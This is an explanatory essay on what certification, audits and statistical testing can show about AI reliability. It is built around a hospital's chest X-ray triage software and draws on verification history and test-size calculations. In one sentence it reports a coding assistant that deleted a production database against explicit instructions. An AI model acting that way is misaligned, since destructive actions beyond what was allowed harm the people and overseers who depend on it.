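# What Certification and Process Assurance Can Show About the Reliability of AI Systems

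## What reliability, certification and assurance mean

Certification is an issuing body's formal statement that a named product, process, organisation or person meets stated criteria. Household appliances carry energy labels, factories hold quality-management certificates, and many goods sold in the European Union must bear the CE mark. The practice has also reached artificial intelligence. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) found one government programme already running, in Malta, and several more in preparation. Assurance is a wider term for all the work of producing justified confidence in a claim about a system, and a certificate is one possible product of that work.

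Buyers want certificates because they cannot check a product's quality themselves. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. The first becomes apparent only over many observations, usually more than a single buyer can make. The second, such as how thoroughly the maker tested the product, cannot be observed from outside at all. Reliability belongs to the first kind. A hospital that tries out software for a week will learn whether it runs, but almost nothing about an error that affects one in a thousand patients.

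### A hospital and its X-rays

Chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom have waited more than 30 days for a report. One remedy is triage software, which analyses each X-ray as it arrives and moves those that appear abnormal to the front of the radiologists' queue. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (2026) describes one such tool, used in a randomised trial, which also marks the suspicious region and labels the finding.

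A hospital that wants to buy such a system might require the software to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 urgent cases. A miss is an urgent film that the software does not flag. False alarms take up radiologists' time, and the hospital would limit them separately.

That requirement is strict. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system on films that included 501 urgent cases. The system passed 4 of the urgent cases as normal at a cautious setting (about 8 in 1,000) and 28 at the default setting (about 56 in 1,000). In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of autonomous X-ray sorting and found a pooled miss rate of about 22 in 1,000, but this covered all abnormal films, including those with nothing urgent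 on them. Rates in individual studies ranged from about 1 in 1,000, in work by Vasilev's own group, to 1 in 3.

The software's four misses at the cautious setting were a mass that a CT scan confirmed, a small shadow that CT did not confirm, a nodule that other scans showed to be a lymph node, and suspected minor changes after tuberculosis. Whether the software failed four times or once depends on what the hospital calls urgent, so the hospital has to define "urgent" before any reliability figure means much.

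### Reliability belongs to a system in a place

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, for a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. They say a generative model fails if it reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning, but does its job if it notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a human.

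The conditions of use are the mix of inputs, users and surroundings that the system meets in operation, together with their frequencies. Engineers call this the operational profile, and the frequencies matter as much as the list. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) puts the idea in a formula for systems that sort inputs into classes:

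$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $x$ is an input, $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ describes how likely $x$ is to arrive next, and $I(x)$ equals 1 if the system misclassifies $x$ and 0 otherwise. So $\lambda$ is the chance that the system misclassifies the next input. For the hospital's requirement, $x$ ranges over urgent films only.

The software determines $I$, and the hospital determines $\mathrm{Op}$. In an invented example, the software misses 0.2 in 1,000 urgent films that show something large, and 10 in 1,000 that show something small and half hidden behind the heart. At a hospital where 5% of urgent films are of the second kind, it misses 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.69 in 1,000 and meets the requirement. At a hospital where 20% are of that kind, the same software misses 0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.16 in 1,000.

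In practice, detection rates differ widely between findings. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran one CE-marked product at its factory setting on chest radiographs from 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. It detected 91% of visible fractures and 64% of visible cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The overall miss rate would therefore change with the mix of patients.

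Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, pointed out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. Operating systems, for example, can differ greatly in reliability from one site to another. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules, add another way for reliability to vary between sites. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. They scored it by how often it ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

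The training data were part of the explanation. About 34% of the films from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against roughly 1% from the other, so a rule based only on a film's source scored 0.861. Networks could identify the source more than 99.9% of the time. When Zech and colleagues equalised the pneumonia rates at the two training sites, they no longer found a significant drop in performance in Indiana.

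### Accuracy, safety, security and trustworthiness

Accuracy is the share of right answers on a fixed collection of test cases. If 1 film in 100 is urgent, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate and misses every urgent patient. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, show a related gap between capability and reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database against explicit instructions. The paper also reports that, across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

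However, they use "reliability" more broadly than engineers do. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness to disturbance and the ability to predict one's own failures, and it deliberately excludes the success rate. An agent that fails a task every time gets the highest score for consistency of outcome, even though its reliability is zero by the definition used here.

Safety concerns harm, which a reliable system can still cause. Software that flags every film as urgent meets the hospital's requirement because it never misses a case, but a patient with a collapsed lung has to wait behind two hundred healthy people. Software that crashes every other night and leaves the films in order of arrival is unreliable, but the patients are no worse off than before the hospital bought it.

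Security means protection against people who try to make the system fail. A reliability figure assumes that inputs occur as often as they do in ordinary use, and that assumption fails when an attacker chooses the input. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, describes a robot whose mechanical parts are shown to a safety board to meet their reliability targets, although a doctored image or a malicious sensor feed could still make the robot move dangerously.

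Trustworthiness is the loosest of these terms. It usually covers reliability, fairness, privacy, explainability and more. Suppose the X-ray software misses 8 of 10,000 urgent cases, which is within the limit, but all 8 are among the 500 patients who came in by wheelchair and were X-rayed sitting down. The miss rate for those patients is 16 in 1,000. The system is reliable by the hospital's definition, but few people would call it fair.

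### Failures per demand and failures per hour

For a system that acts only when needed, such as a reactor protection system, reliability is measured by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when called on once. Littlewood gives the example of the British nuclear station Sizewell B, where the protection software had to achieve 1 in 1,000 (engineers first asked for 1 in 10,000, but relaxed the figure after reassessing the whole plant). For systems that run continuously, the target is a failure rate. Littlewood cites a requirement of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control. A third kind of target limits downtime, such as the 3 seconds a year allowed by an American air traffic control project.

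The X-ray requirement limits the probability of failure on demand, and each urgent film is a demand. To convert this limit into failures per year, the hospital needs to know how many urgent films it has each year. With 1,000 urgent films a year, software exactly at the limit would miss about one patient a year.

Probability can describe a program's failures even when the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Many programs are deterministic, and a trained network with fixed settings can be too. Littlewood distinguishes a fault, which is a defect in the system, from a failure, which is an occasion in use when the system does the wrong thing. Suppose the software misses a collapsed lung whenever pacemaker wires are arranged in a certain way. The fault is there from the first day, but nobody knows when the next patient with that arrangement will arrive,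 so the timing of failures is uncertain even if the program contains no randomness. Language-model agents often do contain some, which adds a second source of uncertainty.

The formula for $\lambda$ also assumes that each input arrives independently of the last, which is fairly often untrue in hospitals. An epidemic brings many similar films in one week, and a badly adjusted X-ray machine spoils a whole morning's images, so misses may cluster even where the yearly average looks fine.

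### Who certifies what

Certificates can cover different things. An X-ray system might be sold with one certificate for its software, one for the process the maker uses to train and test that software, one for the maker's management system (for AI, the standard is ISO/IEC 42001), and one for the engineer who ran the tests. Only the first is directly about the software the hospital will use.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard of definitions, provides the usual terms for who does the checking. It defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The maker is the first party. The second party is a buyer or anyone else with a user's interest, including a regulator who acts for consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in what is being assessed. Under these definitions, a maker's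 own statement is a "declaration", and only a third party can certify. A consultant the maker hires and controls counts as the first party.

Other authors are less strict. Cihon and colleagues allow for self-certification, though they note the conflict of interest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines third-party assessors as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that definition, another department of the same company might qualify.

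Accreditation is one level above certification. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or the Standards Council of Canada, attests that a certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. It does not assess the X-ray software itself. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from CDEI, the British government's centre for data ethics, considers a similar step for AI, in which assurance firms and individual assessors would hold certificates. It also reports that in other sectors certification was consistently among the last parts of the system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment.

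"Audit" and "assurance" are more confusing because sources define them differently. ISO/IEC defines an audit as gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets requirements. An audit can produce a list of shortcomings without leading to a certificate. Kim and colleagues borrow their distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and assurance also examines the processes behind them. In their scheme, an AI audit looks at outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance covers process and outcomes throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers call much the same activity an audit. Kapusta and colleagues use "assurance" to mean the grounds for confidence, and ISO describes a certificate as "written assurance". Someone who reads "assurance" in a brochure therefore needs to find out which meaning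 the seller intends.

The term "assurance case", by contrast, has a fairly stable meaning. It is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case if the claim is about safety.

### From the certificate to the ward

A certificate records that a certification body found that an object met specified criteria at a particular time. According to ISO/IEC, such a statement is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. A hospital wants to conclude that the system will work there next year, and drawing that conclusion from the certificate requires four further premises.

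1. The criteria matter for reliability. Cihon and colleagues call a breakdown here "means-ends decoupling": the maker meets every criterion and the purpose of the scheme goes unserved. If C asks for a risk register and a record of the training data, software that misses 50 urgent cases in 1,000 can pass. Kim and colleagues, whose own framework scores both process and outcomes, say openly that they do not try to establish a causal link between the two.

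2. The evidence was sound. B may have been wrong about O, especially if it read only documents that the maker supplied. Cihon and colleagues recommend qualified, independent assessors who gather evidence of their own. Accreditation helps with this premise and does little for the other three.

3. The deployed version is the assessed one. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) lists gradual change through successive releases among the traits of AI that fit badly with established product certification. Pan and colleagues would have engineers retest the affected parts after any change of model, prompt, tool or workflow. The change can be tiny. In the trial by Schalekamp and colleagues, a different setting on the same software raised the number of missed urgent cases from 4 to 28.

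4. The conditions of use are the same. Indiana was the counterexample for Zech and colleagues. Equipment can do it too: *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) found that a chest X-ray network carried over to machines with the same type of response function, the relation between the radiation a detector receives and the image it produces, and did not carry over to machines with a different type. A hospital that replaces its detectors next spring may be outside the tested conditions without having touched the software.

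Confidence in such a chain falls faster than one might expect as premises are added. A reader who gives each of the four premises a 90% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put only about 66% on all four together. The remaining 34% is the chance that at least one premise is false and the certificate is therefore no longer a reason to think the software is good, though the software may still be good.

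The information needed to check the premises is also split among several parties. Anyone can read the criteria if the scheme publishes them. The assessor holds the evidence, and the maker knows what went into the latest release. Only the hospital knows which patients and machines the software will be used with, though the hospital may never have counted them.

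## How ideas of trustworthy AI have changed

The four premises needed to infer from a certificate that a system works would matter much less if a reader could tell this from the program's text, as some early computer scientists hoped. In 1962 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed that programmers should prove their programs correct instead of trying them out. He repeated the proposal in a short draft, *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (McCarthy, 1985), where he compared testing a program on examples to checking a theorem by substituting numbers. He wrote that the programmer should instead prove that the program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must do, and let a computer check the proof.

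Similarly, C. A. R. Hoare wrote in 1969 that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise left out that phrase when he quoted Hoare in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), and a reader wrote in to complain about the omission.

### The quarrel over program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked the idea of proving programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through the work of colleagues, who read the proof, restate it in their own terms and use it in other work, and sometimes find a mistake. One published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. They thought nobody would check a program's proof this way. A 300-line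 program might need a 20,000-line proof, which no one would read, so the proof could not add to anyone's confidence in the program.

This argument has not held up well. McCarthy (1989) replied in a draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, that supporters had always known the proofs would be too long and dull for people to check, which was why they wanted computers to do it. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no real-life program would ever pass such a check, but programmers have since verified a compiler and an operating-system kernel.

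Another objection in the same paper has lasted. Because people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, getting from one to the other involves a step that no formal proof covers. A programmer whose computer prints "VERIFIED" knows that the program matches its specification but, according to De Millo and colleagues, does not know how reliable or safe it is, or what it will do outside its limits. They also feared complacency. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs were not supposed to have any.

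Leslie Lamport replied in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the paper had compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in, though he granted that there were quite a few of them.

The dispute resumed in 1988, when the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle. He reasoned that a proof is about abstract objects, while a computer is a physical object whose behavior people can learn only by observation. An angry published reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of poor scholarship and of inventing the goal of an absolute guarantee. Other critics, whom Barwise quotes, compared verification to physical science, which makes accurate predictions without claiming certainty.

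Barwise thought Fetzer was too pessimistic about programs. He argued that engineers understand computers well enough to model them faithfully, so a correct proof is usually a good sign that the machine will behave as the proof concludes. He worried more about the setting in which a program is used, because a program may carry out an algorithm perfectly even when the algorithm is wrong for the job. He wrote that modelling a computer is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the users and their habits.

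McCarthy made much the same division, using an airport as his example. One specification for a landing-control program relates its inputs to its outputs, such as the rule that it clears a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. A mathematical proof is enough to show that the program does this. Another specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on the sensors and radio working, the pilots obeying instructions, and every plane using the system. For the X-ray software, a proof might show that every film scoring above a threshold goes to the front of the queue, but it could not show that urgent films score above the threshold, because that depends on the patients and the images.

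### Checking expert systems

Much of the AI of the 1980s consisted of expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, Rushby (1988) warned that without "compelling evidence" that such software would do its job, people should not use it in many places where it could help. He quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who said that the rules developers get by studying people are inconsistent and incomplete. Developers then add a new rule for each case that the old ones miss, and end up with a program whose behaviour is hard to predict.

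Others were more hopeful. According to *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, verification was possible if developers documented their requirements properly. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) formally defined consistency.

Consistency matters because sensible rules can conflict. Suppose one rule flags every chest X-ray that shows air around the lung, and another exempts every X-ray of a patient who already has a chest drain. The rules give opposite answers for a patient who has both. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists such faults among the reasons expert systems died out.

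*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed work from 1985 onwards and found that researchers concentrated on expert systems until the early 1990s, then turned in the 2010s to systems that learn from data. Unlike an expert system, a network trained on X-rays has no rules to inspect. The aims of assurance also grew. In 1988 Rushby asked whether software would perform its function. Batarseh and colleagues define assurance as a process that also makes a system's results explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair.

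### Principles

By then "trustworthy AI" was also the name of a policy. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI, and in April 2019 this High-Level Expert Group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. It started from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and drew seven requirements from them:

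- people can oversee the system and still make their own decisions
- the system is technically robust, and safe to use
- it protects privacy, and its makers manage their data properly
- people can find out how it works and what it can't do
- it treats people fairly, and people of all kinds can use it
- its makers consider its effects on society and the environment
- someone is answerable for what it does

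The guidelines were voluntary and came with a long list of questions that developers could use to assess themselves. As soon as they came out, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that pressure from industry had turned the group's "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, into mere "critical concerns".

A hospital has a more practical difficulty with the guidelines, because their requirement of technical robustness covers accuracy and reliability but gives no figure for either. The experts could hardly have set one for every use of AI, so they left that work to others.

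Later schemes often left out error rates too. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer combine three grounds for trust (ability, benevolence and integrity) with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in a grid of twelve cells. Each cell has its own questions about, for example, a bank's mortgage software, but none are about how often the software is wrong.

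### Documents and maturity levels

Once principles for trustworthy AI existed, buyers and regulators wanted evidence that makers followed them. Much of that evidence was documents. In 2018 researchers proposed model cards, short reports that accompany a trained model and state its intended uses and test results. Companies also set up internal audits.

The Capability Maturity Model, which dates from the 1980s, provided a pattern for AI management procedures. It places a software organisation on one of five levels, from improvised work to continuous improvement. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, describe how similar maturity models spread to AI. Two members of the team had published their own five-level model in 2025, but they abandoned the format after the team interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in spring 2026.

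The interviews showed why ranking organisations on a single scale was not enough. One interviewee designs driver-assistance systems with a target of one failure in a hundred million hours. Another works in a government ministry where 94% of staff use generative AI every day while officials are still writing the policies. Bosch and colleagues concluded that the same arrangements can be healthy in one organisation and dangerous in another. Their new model scores an organisation on eight dimensions, including human oversight and the authority it gives to AI agents, and a higher score is not necessarily better. This is fairer to the organisations, but a hospital could read all eight scores for the maker of its X-ray software without learning the software's miss rate.

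Research on assurance has a similar gap. Batarseh and colleagues graded more than 200 papers on ten yes-or-no criteria. Authors can meet two of these by declaring success, and none depends on how the system behaved once people were using it. Model cards do better because they report test results, but those results describe a model before it is used in any particular hospital.

### Understanding the component or depending on it less

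Rushby returned to the subject 36 years after his NASA report, with Robin Bloomfield, another specialist in the safety of critical computer systems. They contrast two ways of gaining confidence in a system that contains AI. One, the "trustworthiness" perspective, is to gain confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination.

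The "dependability" perspective starts from the rule in traditional safety engineering that engineers must understand almost completely how any critical part behaves. Developers arrive at a neural network's behaviour by experiment, and nobody understands it that thoroughly. On this view, engineers should therefore trust the network as little as possible and design the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on it, usually by adding simpler parts that check or override it.

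This works well for an unmanned aircraft whose only safety requirement is to stay inside a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and conventional guidance can turn it back, so showing that it meets the requirement doesn't depend on understanding the learned software that flies it the rest of the time.

A self-driving car is harder to check. Any check on the steering depends on where the pedestrians are, and engineers have no good way to find pedestrians without a learned component. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A safety check that relied on the same software's output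 would not have helped. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore concede that perception tasks need both perspectives, and they describe a continuum between the two. A designer might combine two different perception systems, claim modest confidence in the pair, and keep a crude but well-understood emergency brake as a backup.

The X-ray software only does perception, and no simple program can spot a collapsed lung that the network has missed. The hospital can still decide how much depends on the network, which changes the harm a miss can do even if the miss rate stays the same. If a radiologist reads every film within four hours, regardless of the software's output, a miss delays the patient by four hours at most. If the software signs off normal films by itself, a miss may mean that nobody ever finds the collapsed lung.

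Bloomfield and Rushby think modest confidence, rather than the level demanded for aircraft, may be enough for systems built to do one specific job, such as decision support for medical images. They think statistical testing could help to provide that confidence.

A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) were blunter. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They want regulators to look at the deployed system and its setting, not just the model. This advice is easy to follow where ordinary software can check the AI's output. But they admit that the check will often need AI as well, and that for general-purpose assistants even specifying a correct answer is hard. In those cases somebody needs grounds for confidence in the checker, so the trustworthiness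 perspective is still needed.

### Sufficient correctness and credentials

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts by asking how good the software needs to be. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address to software engineers, Shaw (2026) said that her field still believes it could reason its way to correct programs if it had enough information. It never has enough, because people leave much of what they want unstated.

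She retells a case of a chemical reactor under computer control. The computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers thought they meant settings such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the program left the valve as it was, and the reactor overheated.

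Shaw proposes replacing correctness with "sufficient correctness", which means that the software is good enough for its purpose. The purpose determines which properties matter and how confident the developers must be of each. They need more confidence if a failure would do more harm, and also if the system is more automated, because a human is then less likely to notice trouble in time. Shaw warns that people tend to find new uses for successful products, and that the required confidence should rise with these uses. For example, a hospital might later allow its triage software to sign off films.

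Shaw proposes replacing the traditional specification with a "credential", a list of entries that can grow and change. Each entry records an attribute of the system, its value, the credibility of that value and its provenance, or where the value came from. Several entries can give different values for the same attribute. In Shaw's example, the attribute is latency, the delay before a program responds, and the requirement is at most 10 milliseconds. A benchmark gave 8 ± 2 milliseconds, with high credibility, and observation gave 9 ± 5 milliseconds, with low credibility.

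The credential below is for the X-ray software, assuming the hospital is considering the product that Schalekamp and colleagues tested. The hospital's own trial and the maker's certificate are invented.

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent films missed | At most 1 in 1,000 | 95% confidence needed | Hospital's requirement |
| Urgent films missed | About 8 in 1,000 | Medium | Schalekamp and colleagues: 4 misses in 501, cautious setting |
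| Urgent films missed | None in 300 | Low | Hospital's own trial |
| Urgent films missed, patients X-rayed sitting down | Unknown | None | Nobody has measured it |
| Maker follows stated risk procedures | Yes | High | Management-system certificate |

The certificate is the most credible evidence in the table but the least relevant to the requirement. Software that misses 5 in 1,000 urgent films would have about a 22% chance of missing none in 300, so the hospital's own trial doesn't rule out that miss rate, though it looks encouraging. Even if the hospital counts only the mass that a CT scan confirmed, the published rate is still too high, at about 2 in 1,000.

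The provenance field also shows the hospital when an entry is out of date. If the maker releases a new version, both measured miss rates describe software that the hospital no longer runs. Even a change of data can matter. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By Shaw's account, the company had validated its code in February and considered the new file only data.

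Shaw suggests combining entries with methods borrowed from systematic reviews, but she gives no rule for weighing an entry rated "medium" with a result of 8 in 1,000 against one rated "low" with a result of none in 300. She also wants a field guide that compares assurance techniques by cost, coverage and rigour so that engineers can choose among them, but nobody has written one yet.

### Trusting and relying

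Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word to use about AI. Annette Baier, in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trusting from merely relying. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed if it fails, but they may feel betrayed if a friend fails them, because they were counting on the friend's goodwill. Metzinger made a similar point in criticizing his own expert group. He argued that the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes no sense because only people can be trustworthy.

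Singh and Mayer, drawing on management research, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a party that one cannot monitor or control. Reliance can have other causes, such as a lack of alternatives. For example, a hospital with two radiologists and a thousand unread films may rely on software that it does not trust. Singh and Mayer also look for benevolence in the combination of the technology and the organisation around it, rather than in the algorithm alone.

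On this view, the hospital relies on the software and trusts its maker to do things such as report faults and give notice before changing settings. The hospital needs different evidence for each, because an honest maker can still sell poor software. A low miss rate is a reason to rely on the software, while the case for trusting the maker rests on its past conduct.

That leaves the question of what could justify relying on an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an answer they call computational reliabilism. It builds on reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. According to Goldman, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. For example, people are justified in believing what they see without knowing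 any optics.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a computer process is reliable: verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up when assumptions change, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the expert knowledge behind it. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the idea to medicine in 2021, arguing that a doctor with good evidence of this sort can be justified in believing the output of an opaque program. Whether the doctor should act on that output is a separate and partly ethical question.

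The generality problem, an old objection to reliabilism, applies here. Any single result belongs to many processes at once. When the software passes a film as normal, the process can be described as the software reading any film, reading films from portable X-ray machines, or reading films of patients with pacemakers. Each of these processes has its own miss rate, and reliabilism gives no rule for choosing which one justifies the belief. The choice can matter a great deal. Zech and colleagues found that their pneumonia network did well on films from the hospitals that supplied its training data but worse on films from Indiana.

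A reliabilist can reply that the hospital's purpose determines which process is relevant. The hospital wants to know about its own urgent films, so the relevant process is this software under the hospital's own conditions of use. A record from elsewhere counts to the extent that the conditions there were similar. This answer is reasonable in principle, but a more narrowly defined process has fewer past cases, and a hospital buying the software for the first time has none of its own. It then has to rely on expert knowledge and on how the maker built and checked the software. Those are reasons to expect a low miss rate, but they are not enough to determine how low it is.

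## What testing can show about reliability

To measure the software's miss rate, somebody has to run it on urgent films and count the misses. Those films are only a sample of the ones the hospital will receive, so poor software may pass the test by luck. The hospital can calculate how many films it needs to make that unlikely.

### Counting cases without a miss

Suppose the software misses a fraction $p$ of urgent films, and each film is a separate chance to fail. The software gets one film right with probability $1-p$, and $n$ films in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The hospital chooses a confidence level $C$, say 99%, and makes the test long enough that software with miss rate $p$ would get through it only 1 time in 100, which is $1-C$. Solving $(1-p)^n = 1-C$ for $n$ gives

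$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $C = 0.99$, the hospital needs 4,603 urgent films without a miss. At 95% confidence, it needs 2,995. Software with a miss rate above $p$ would be even less likely to pass.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates figures that come to about $3/p$ cases for 95% confidence and $4.6/p$ for 99%. The same formulas can be used to work out which failure rates a completed test rules out. If a hospital trial finds no misses in 300 urgent films, it rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above roughly 3/300, or 10 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

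Urgent films are also rare. If 2% of films are urgent, the hospital needs about 230,000 films to find 4,603 urgent ones. A hospital with 1,000 urgent films a year would take more than four and a half years to collect 4,603.

The 99% is the chance that the test rejects a product slightly worse than the target, not the chance that a product that passes is good. Suppose 1,000 products take the test, of which 990 miss slightly more than 1 in 1,000 and 10 never miss. About 10 of the poor products pass by luck, along with all 10 good ones, so about half of the products that pass are poor. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target, but calculating that chance requires an estimate of how common poor software was before testing. Bayesian methods make that estimate numerical, and assessors may draw on evidence about the maker's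 process to choose it.

Good software will often fail this test too. A product that misses 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 10% chance of getting through 4,603 films without a miss. A product that misses 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, the maker would need software that misses only about 1 in 90,000.

The hospital could allow for this by permitting a miss or two and testing for longer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report on driverless cars from the research organisation RAND, give the general formula:

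$$C = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} R^{N-i} (1-R)^i$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $k$ is the number of failures allowed, and $R = 1-p$ is the chance of getting one case right. For the X-ray software at 99% confidence, allowing one miss raises the number of urgent films required from 4,603 to 6,636, and allowing two raises it to about 8,400.

The hospital has to choose $k$ before it starts. If it plans for no misses, sees one, and only then decides to continue to 6,636 films, software at the limit gets a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 1% to about 1.6%.

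If the maker changes the software after a miss, the count restarts at zero. Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and the earlier record can't show whether it did. If the software missed the 4,000th film and was then repaired, the test would therefore need at least 8,603 urgent films in all.

### Stricter targets

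The amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the reliability target. The table below uses figures and rules from Littlewood and from Ladkin and Littlewood. The years are for one copy of the software running day and night.

| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | Failure-free testing for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
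| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Runs 10,000 hours between failures on average | 30,000 hours | 46,000 hours (5 years) |
| Runs 100,000 hours between failures on average | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours (52 years) |
| Runs 100 million hours between failures on average | 300 million hours | 460 million hours (52,000 years) |

Even a long clean record supports only a modest prediction. Littlewood cites a result from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*: a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another $t$. A simple version of the argument starts with an assessor who finds every failure rate $\lambda$ equally plausible. After $t$ failure-free hours, the assessor's beliefs about $\lambda$ follow the density $t e^{-\lambda t}$, and the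 chance of surviving a further $s$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t} e^{-\lambda s}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

This equals one half when $s = t$. By the same reasoning, a system that has run for one year without failure has a 1 in 11 chance of running for ten more years without failure.

Aircraft software has to meet targets stricter than any in the table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years to see one failure, which is far too few for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli added that testers can rarely afford more than ten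 copies.

They also asked whether developers could reach the reliability target sooner by fixing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

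Littlewood explains that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Each repair therefore improves reliability less than the one before, and the next fault takes longer to find. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

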